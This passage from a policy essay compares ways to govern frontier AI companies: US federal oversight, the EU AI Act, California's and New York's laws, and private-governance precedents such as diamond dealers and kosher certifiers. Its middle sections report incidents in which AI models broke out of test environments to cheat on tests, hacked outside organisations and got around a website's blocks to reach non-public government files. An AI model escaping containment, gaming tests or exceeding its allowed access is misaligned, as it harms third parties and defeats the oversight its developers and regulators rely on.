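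The threat of a shutdown deters carelessness only if careful companies are less likely to be shut down. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company 500 and a safety programme costs 40. If the programme cuts the chance of a shutdown from 10% to 1%, it saves the company an expected 45 and is barely worth buying. If officials act on alarm or politics, so that the programme cuts the chance only from 10% to 8%, it saves an expected 10, and the company will not buy it, even though the threat is just as frightening. In that case, published standards and smaller penalties would do more for safety than a harsher shutdown.

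### What the government can find out for itself

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began under Biden. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and does not regulate. The centre tests models for danger, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market.

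In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. The centre stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By November it still had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics in the story worried that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money.

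The centre would benefit from the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million per engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. FINRA's budget, by comparison, is $1.3 billion. The SRO that Thomas proposes would be much better funded than the centre meant to form the core of its supervisor. The supervisor might therefore struggle to tell whether the SRO was enforcing its rules, which is the problem in van Koten's model.

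Officials now depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by outside testers they select. The auditors under the Joint Commitment will not change this much, since the companies will hire them. The visa incident involved applications to the government, so officials had an unusually good chance of noticing it, but most failures inside an AI company would not appear in government records. The planned incident reporting system may help, but without a penalty for failing to report, it will work best for incidents that companies are willing to disclose.

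The government's inability to see inside the companies is the weakest part of the federal backstop. Even an agency with modest powers could at least embarrass a company, as INPO does, or warn Congress, if it had good inspectors. Without them, it will tend to learn of a problem once the harm is public.

### Whether Washington would act

The administration has been much more willing to respond to specific incidents than to make general rules. It moved quickly against Fable 5 and answered the visa incident with a stern warning. But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the growth of AI, and he described it as a race with China that would have a winner and a loser. A president who thinks this way will be reluctant to hold back an American company for long, and the companies know this.

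The administration's attitude could change, and a serious AI accident might make a law possible within weeks. But nobody can plan around that, and a company deciding how much to spend on safety this year has to consider what officials will do before any accident.

The threat of federal action is enough to make AI companies avoid alarming the government, but it is too weak to make them keep detailed safety promises. The closest parallel is the European Commission's position with carmakers before 2006, although the Commission received reliable emissions figures every year and was prepared to propose a law.

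### Companies that ask for rules

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leaders of several AI companies asked for limits on themselves, although most theories of self-regulation assume that companies want to avoid regulation. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected the statements two days later in *AI leaders beg*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before each further step. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global pact.

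Amodei had made a similar appeal on 12 September, and Altman had agreed within hours. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

One explanation is that the companies are in a race that none of them can leave alone. Suppose there are two companies, and a safety programme costs 20. If only one company runs it, customers worth 30 move to the faster rival. Suppose also that a disaster would hurt both companies, with an expected cost to each of 40 if neither runs the programme, 20 if one does and nothing if both do. The result for a company is then:

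| | Rival runs the programme | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs the programme | loses 20 | loses 70 |
| Company skips it | gains 10 | loses 40 |

Each company does better by skipping the programme, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and each loses 40. A law that required both to run it and added 15 in paperwork would cost each 35. Both would sensibly ask for that law, even though neither would run the programme without it. This fits Anthropic's reason for dropping its earlier guarantee and Amodei's comment that the only way to ensure that everyone complies is "to mandate it in law".

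The other explanation is capture. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says that Amodei's plan would create costs that giants can afford but start-ups can't. American railroads set a precedent when they sought federal regulation after failing to restrain competition privately. Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies want a law to stop a dangerous race or to stop competition.

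The strength of the capture argument depends on whom the rules would cover. If compliance cost $50 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $5 billion model but ruin a start-up that spends $20 million on one. Thomas's threshold would exempt the start-up, and companies that can afford to cross it are unlikely to be put off by the paperwork. His treatment of downloadable models is more worrying. Businesses could use only those that had passed safety tests and were on an official register. There may be good safety reasons for this, since anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but it would also protect companies that sell access to closed models.

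The companies' conduct gives some support to each explanation. According to Amodei, Anthropic recently pushed back its releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model in September because of safety concerns. Such delays cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay is, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice. But Anthropic's draft bill would have given the government considerably narrower power than Amodei later described in public. A company also risks little by asking for regulation while the president opposes it and Congress can't agree on any. A better test would be whether the companies lobbied against a strict bill that was close to passing.

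Both explanations can be true of the same company, which might honestly want a rule and also want to write it to suit itself. Thomas's independent board and supervisor would help in either case, because they would give the companies a binding rule without letting them choose its contents.

The reversal also weakens the usual government threat. In the standard models, a company runs a voluntary programme because it fears that a law will follow if it doesn't. A company that would welcome the law doesn't have that reason to make self-regulation succeed. It may still fear a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5. That fear gives it a reason to prevent incidents that would alarm officials, but also to keep quiet about any that occur.

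## Frontier AI under European, state and other national laws

US federal officials cannot fine an AI company for breaking a safety promise, but California can, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The European Union can fine companies that neglect the risks of their models, and Australia plans a regulator with the power to impose penalties. Any government backstop needs legal power, independent information and the will to act. These governments could fill part of the gap in federal enforcement if they have all three.

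### The EU's rules and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

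Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus did not change that date, but it delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

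The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice gives the detail. The Commission's AI Office developed the Code with companies and other interested parties. Under the Code's safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework for managing severe risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

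*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. Meta is the most prominent company that refused to sign. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send the others more requests for information, so Meta can expect closer questioning.

European carmakers made their 1998 promise before there was a law, and their progress slowed when no law seemed imminent. The AI companies signed their Code after the Act had passed, so they can use it to make compliance easier but not to avoid legislation. They therefore have less to gain from signing it and then losing interest.

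### From a request to a recall

The AI Office has three main powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence:

1. It can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

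The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a company solely for refusing to hand over information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Before it evaluates a model or orders a change, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This gives the EU several steps between a request and a ban that the US federal government lacks. The Commission can take these steps without asking the Parliament or the Council.

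Legal power is therefore the strongest part of the European backstop, and staffing is one of the weakest. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using these powers had 36 people when they took effect. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, but it can't replace permanent inspectors.

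### The first test of the AI Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked Hugging Face. The models were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic said that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from "a company blog post". The complaint appears in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese report on the start of enforcement. Since then the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. Both could bring it information that the developers would rather withhold, if people are willing to use them.

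On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Christoph had argued in May that routine requests soon after the start date would show companies that the office did not intend to wait for something to go wrong before acting.

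The office also pursued the breaches, sending formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

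On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, it had not fined anyone. This is normal for the Commission, which opened cases within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, but imposed no fines from them in the first year.

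The case may fail because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt this. If the experts are right, the Act would not cover a stage of development at which models have already escaped and attacked other organisations.

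### California's SB 53

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Thomas proposes for his SRO. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Each company chooses its own approach, but the framework must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

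A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it publishes no framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. No case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks a promise in its framework, but the company can avoid this by changing the framework first. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release. If the company gives them only one week, it can be sued. If it first rewrites the framework to promise one week, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its guarantee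 for new models, therefore risks only bad publicity.

The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a model can hack another company without its developer having to report it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face breach met the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of that definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

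*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and has the state verify what they say. The report concludes that California must improve its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 gives no agency the right to test a model, which is a serious fault in a law meant to give officials early warning. Every three months, each company sends the state its own summary of any catastrophic risks it has found in its internal use of its models.

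Employees are the state's best independent source of information. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large companies to give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

California seems willing to go further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the sponsor, now calls the veto a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that the Attorney General has joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development. An official who campaigns for a stricter law is more likely than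 most to enforce the existing one, although campaigning takes far less effort than suing a company with good lawyers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have broken it yet. The final version copies much of SB 53, including the duty to obey one's own framework and the narrow definition of a critical incident. The law firm Davis Polk describes the main differences:

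- The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.
- Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the large developers will pay for it.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.
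- The law has no protection for whistleblowers.

New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers reduced them before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The new office may matter more than the fines. It can write rules to carry out the law, a power that California's agency mostly lacks, and its parent department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

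Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### How close the laws come to Braithwaite's scheme

In Braithwaite's 1982 scheme, companies write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them.

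| | EU AI Act | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules? | The company, within duties set by the Act | The company | The company, and a state office can add requirements |
| Who approves them in advance? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who inspects? | The AI Office, which can test the model | Nobody, though the state reads company reports | Nobody, though a state office reads company reports |
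| Who punishes? | The Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Must an insider report management's refusals? | No, but there is a confidential channel | No, but the law protects safety staff who do | No |

California and New York have adopted the scheme's central idea, which is to make it illegal for a company to break its own rules. The Joint Commitment does not do this. In Europe the offence is breaking the Act, so a company's failure to follow its own framework is mainly evidence the Commission can use in a broader case about whether the company managed its risks properly.

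The lack of an approval step is a bigger problem in the American states. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing can be sued if it stops after one, but a court could enforce almost nothing in a promise of "appropriate" testing. A law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Braithwaite's scheme guarded against this by requiring agency approval and setting a legal minimum.

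One New York legislator proposed something similar in a May 2026 bill, which would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for the frameworks, according to the New York State Senate's (2026) summary. The bill had not left committee by June. The EU already has a partial substitute in binding commitments, which a company proposes and the Commission accepts. However, that procedure begins only when the Commission is worried about a particular model.

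### What the fines amount to

SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be about 0.2% of annual revenue, or 17 hours of revenue. Christoph estimates that the EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. This implies annual revenue of more than €300 billion, at which rate Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. Its maximum EU fine would be roughly ten thousand times its maximum Californian fine for one violation.

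California's limit applies to each violation, and a careless company might commit many, but even a hundred would cost at most $100 million. If a safety programme cost Alphabet $200 million a year, the company would save money by skipping it and paying the penalties for all hundred violations. The state laws must therefore rely mainly on embarrassment. A public finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers and help people who are suing it, but embarrassment alone did not make the owner of Peach Bottom change its behaviour.

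Europe's fines are large enough to matter even if they are unlikely. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A 10% chance of paying that maximum has an expected cost of €60 million, which would justify a fairly large safety team.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his complaint about "50 discordant" state standards. In spring 2026 his national policy framework called for overriding state laws, including those regulating AI development. DWT's lawyers thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

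An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, a federal agency has to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a statute that pre-empts it by replacing state rules on the same subject. Congress had passed no such statute for frontier AI by early December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

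Both states can also let a company follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of their own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Davis Polk noted that no such standard existed.

The possibility that Congress will pre-empt state laws weakens them even while they remain in force. A company that sees an even chance of Congress replacing them within two years has less reason to build an expensive compliance system. Pre-emption also gives companies something to gain from federal regulation, because a weak federal law that cancelled stricter state laws could reduce their duties. Anthropic's draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws, drew criticism partly for this reason. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which probably makes such a bill harder to pass unless it imposes real duties.

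### Australia and Britain

On 10 November 2026 Australia announced six planned duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had not said how large the penalties would be or when it would introduce the law.

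The plan came out alongside a review of a June incident in which an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around a website's blocks and reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal. The government says the model obtained no personal details. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from the review, including one to consider compulsory incident reports with deadlines. If Parliament passes the plan, the right to independent evaluations would give Australia better information than California has. For now, Australia has shown it is willing to act but has no new legal power, and a company deciding what to do this year can only guess what the law will be.

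Britain has relied on best practice and voluntary principles. In December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

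Britain's position is nearly the opposite of California's. Its AI Security Institute is much better funded than the American testing centre, so the British government can probably find out more about a frontier model than any US state government can. But Britain has no frontier AI law to enforce if it finds a problem. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for global cooperation, but that poses little threat to any one company.

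### Can a company simply stay away?

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company could avoid many of the Act's duties by not offering the model there. Suppose a company earns 20% of its revenue in Europe. It would lose that revenue by withdrawing, while the largest fine is 3%, so it would rather stay and risk the fine. An order to withdraw the model would cost the company as much as leaving, which makes it a more serious threat than the fine.

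Withholding one model for a few months costs a company less than leaving the European market. The company could launch the model in the United States, deal with the AI Office later and lose only a few months of the model's European sales. European customers would fall behind American rivals who already had the model, so they would put pressure on the Commission as well as on the company.

Withholding a model from the European market does little to protect Europeans from it. A model that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Paris even if no one there can buy it. The companies may also keep their most capable models for internal use, where the AI Act's exemption for research could leave the Commission with little power over them.

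SB 53 is harder to escape because its duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model, even if they refuse to sell to Californians. Frameworks must also cover the risks of using models internally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state, and moving away would be much more disruptive than delaying a product. California therefore has the firmest hold on these companies, but its fines are the smallest.

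### Foreign regulators and an American industry body

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI lacks a supervisor, and the European Commission could not become one. The Commission has power over companies that offer models in Europe, but it has no authority over an American association itself, whereas the SEC has authority over FINRA. If the association stopped enforcing its rules, the Commission could only pursue the members one at a time for breaking European law.

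The Commission could still influence the association's standards. Companies that sell in Europe would prefer a single set of safety tests that satisfies both the association and the AI Office. If the Commission indicated that the association's tests were too weak to show compliance with the Act, the members would have a reason to strengthen them. The Commission would need good engineers to make that judgement, and it would have to consider how the US government might react if the Commission appeared to be setting rules for American industry.

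California's SB 53 could give the association's rules legal force more directly, although nobody seems to have designed it for that purpose. A company's framework must explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If a company wrote there that it follows the association's testing standard, breaking the standard would also break the framework, and the Attorney General could sue. The company could avoid this by describing the standard as guidance. A useful first test of the Standards Authority would therefore be whether it requires members to promise firmly, in their published frameworks, to follow its rules.

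## Private governance without a regulator: diamonds, kosher food and proposals for AI

Libertarians doubt that an industry body needs a government supervisor. They favour private ordering, in which private parties make and enforce rules without a regulator, through contract, reputation, expulsion or insurance. A private certifier earns a fee for each inspection, while a government agency has to pay for its own, so the certifier has a reason to inspect more. It can also change its rules without waiting for a legislature, and customers who lose faith in it can leave.

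Some trades operate largely without a regulator. A book review from the Independent Institute, a libertarian research centre, describes the diamond market as close to a world in which trade depends "neither on the law nor on the shadow of the law".

### Diamond dealers

Lisa Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied New York diamond dealers, who seal a bargain with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing). The seller often hands over the stone and waits 30 or 60 days for the money, because the buyer needs time to cut the stone. If the buyer never pays, a New York court could take up to three years to award damages, and it would rarely compensate the seller for business lost in the meantime.

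The dealers therefore rely on their club. The Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members when Bernstein wrote, and members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Members must take disputes with each other to arbitrators they elect from among themselves. Around 150 disputes a year reached the club, and most ended in compulsory conciliation before any hearing. The arbitrators can award whatever they think fair. One dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone had to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

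The club needs no inspectors to catch a buyer who doesn't pay, because the seller knows on the day the money is due. If the buyer loses in arbitration and pays promptly, the club keeps the dispute secret. If the buyer still hasn't paid after ten working days, the club hangs the buyer's photograph on its wall and informs the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty. This can put a dealer out of business almost at once.

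A dealer who cheats loses the profit on future deals, which Bernstein calls a reputation bond. Bernstein uses a model from the economist Robert Sugden to show when this loss is enough to keep dealers honest. If acting honestly costs a dealer *c* in each deal, and the other side's honesty is worth *b*, then honesty pays when the chance of dealing again is greater than *c*/*b*. If *c* is $10,000 and *b* is $50,000, the chance only has to exceed 20%.

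A diamond dealer about to retire has no future deals to lose by cheating. Barak Richman argues in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts* that family ties solve this problem. Dealers inherit their good names from relatives, and the value of the family's reputation keeps them honest through their last transaction. Many cutters and brokers are ultra-Orthodox Jews, to whom a place in the community matters as much as money.

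Even these diamond dealers don't rely on reputation for everything. They usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly because someone might be willing to ruin their reputation for a single very valuable stone. They also guard against lies that would be hard to detect. A broker could tell a seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer writes the offer on an envelope containing the stone and signs across the seal.

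Courts play a small part in enforcing diamond dealers' agreements. They refuse to hear disputes that members have agreed to arbitrate, but they can turn an unpaid award into a court judgment or cancel an award if the arbitrators broke procedure. Bernstein thinks dealers keep their agreements mainly to protect their reputations. Dealers said they offered non-members the same terms as members, though non-members had no duty to arbitrate, and lawsuits between non-members were also rare. This is decent evidence, although some of it is only the dealers' own account of their behavior.

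The club also misused its power. In the early 1980s it expelled a dealer, Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that he published a price list, which made the market more competitive. The club also asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community. The publicity led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the club. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court and eventually won readmission in a settlement. Afterwards the club waited for a court to confirm the judgment against a member before expelling them.

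This story gives the libertarian view some support, since Rapaport had cheated no one and the club could not drive him out of the industry. But it took a lawsuit and a federal investigation to make the club more careful about whom it expelled.

The system has since decayed. Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that the merchants trust one another less and have lost confidence in their arbitration. Bernstein had already seen signs of strain as the trade spread beyond a close community.

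### Kosher food

Kosher certification is a harder test, because the customer usually can't see whether a food is kosher. Timothy Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, describes how badly the American market once worked. In 1925 New York City estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher was not, and trade and consumer groups put the figure higher. By the late 1930s the city and state together had sixteen inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

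Private agencies brought reform in the second half of the century, as packaged food became popular. A factory makes so many packets that inspection costs very little per packet, whereas kosher meat needs constant supervision and a butcher could save a lot by cheating. The largest agency, the Orthodox Union, persuaded food companies that its symbol would increase their sales. It paid its inspectors fixed salaries so that they would not depend on the companies they inspected.

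The agencies also check each other. If one agency certifies a vanilla extract that isn't kosher, no ice cream made with it is kosher either, so the agency that certifies the ice cream looks closely at whoever approved the vanilla. Customers check the agencies too. Only about 8% of people who buy food because it is kosher are religious Jews, but this group reads labels carefully and calls the agencies when, for instance, a product marked as dairy-free lists milk as an ingredient.

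A company that cheats loses the kosher symbol, which typically accounts for 2% to 20% of a product's sales. A careless certification agency risks losing its clients, because other agencies will stop accepting the ingredients it has approved.

The Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year. Its lawyers investigate about 500 doubtful uses of its symbol and act on 50, or one product in 10,000. That figure leaves out anything the agency failed to notice. New York State's inspectors provide a better check. They made more than 3,700 visits to factories between 2005 and 2010 and found only four violations of the kosher fraud law. But these good results came while the state was inspecting factories. In 2011 the state dismissed ten of its eleven inspectors to save money.

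According to Lytton, governments often backed the enforcement of kosher rules. This partly answers a question posed in a libertarian essay from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE): how did observant Jews manage for thousands of years without New Jersey's Bureau of Kosher Enforcement? In the Old World, Jewish community councils had legal authority to decide who could slaughter and sell kosher meat. American certifiers have no such power, but they can still turn to prosecutors and civil courts in the worst cases of fraud, and their symbols would be worth much less if anyone could copy them without punishment.

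Writing for the Cato Institute, Lytton suggests that kosher certification could be a model for food safety, finance and health care, but is cautious about how far the model applies. Private auditors gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the sellers of securities, approved mortgage investments that turned out to be worthless. The head of one kosher certifier told Food Safety News (2013) that kosher inspectors do a narrower job than health inspectors.

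### When private enforcement works

These cases suggest that private enforcement works only if people expect to deal with each other again, someone with a reason to object can detect cheating, and the people who would suffer from it can take their business elsewhere. A diamond seller can refuse credit to a bad payer, and a kosher shopper can buy another brand. The Peanut Corporation's customers could also have bought another brand, but they had no way to detect the cheating.

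Lytton's other example of success is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began testing electrical equipment in 1895 with money from fire insurers. Fire safety seems to break the last condition, because a fire in one building can burn down the neighbours' houses. But insurers would have to pay for those houses too, so they had a reason to find out which products were dangerous, and they required approved materials for cover. By 1922 UL's label was on 500 million products. UL charged manufacturers the same for a test whether the product passed or failed.

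Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best precedent for private safety regulation, because insurers turned harm to bystanders into a cost for the people making decisions. But government soon played a part too. Cities wrote UL's standards into their building codes, and the political scientist Ross Cheit, whom Lytton cites, gives the threat of lawsuits part of the credit for careful testing. The arrangement also relied on insurers being able to pay for fire damage.

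### What the AI proposals need from government

David Sacks, the president's adviser on science and technology, comes closest to saying that AI companies need no new institution. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that when companies wanted help with slowing AI development, Sacks replied that they can agree among themselves not to build superintelligence if they don't want it. He opposed suspending antitrust law for them, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, likewise says that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

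Each company can slow down alone, but its rivals may then take its customers. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may need the antitrust protection that Sacks would deny them. His advice is a good way to test whether a company is sincere, but it does little to stop companies from racing each other.

The Cato Institute's writers accept more government involvement than one might expect. Juan Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the companies' voluntary accord with the White House "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also wants any federal AI law to override state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Overriding them would reduce the number of regulators but would require an act of Congress.

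The Cato Institute warns of a problem with copying FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. A private body that can keep a company out of the market is using public power, so the Constitution requires the government to supervise it. Close supervision then brings back the delays that the private body was meant to avoid. The article argues that over ninety years the SEC went from holding its power in reserve to supervising directly.

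Its alternative is several small private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Competing evaluators would develop the tests, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would set a minimum standard to discourage companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator. Either only a federal agency could block a model or punish a company, or a private evaluator's decision to do so would take effect only after an independent agency had reviewed it.

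In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving competition a larger role. The government would require AI companies to buy the services of a private regulator but let them choose which one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would set the results they all had to achieve and license only those that achieved them.

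Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), says that governments would need enough expertise to judge those results and would have to make the loss of a licence a realistic threat. For example, suppose a private regulator has a licence worth $50 million and could earn an extra $5 million a year by going easy on its clients. If being lax carries a 20% chance each year of losing the licence, the regulator expects to lose $10 million, so it stays strict. If the chance is only 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is less than it would gain by being lax.

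*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of a market for private AI regulators, favours having the government reward these regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. Paying them only for the violations they find would work badly, because AI companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball, proposes that private bodies authorised by government certify AI developers. Joining is voluntary, and developers that join are protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The certifiers compete with each other, and the scheme competes with the ordinary legal system, since developers can stay outside it and face lawsuits without that protection. Ball expects certifiers to hire from the AI industry, and suggests making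 staff sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

| Proposal | Who checks safety | What it needs from government |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | The companies | Courts that hear product liability suits |
| Joint Commitment | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing binding, though the White House arranged it |
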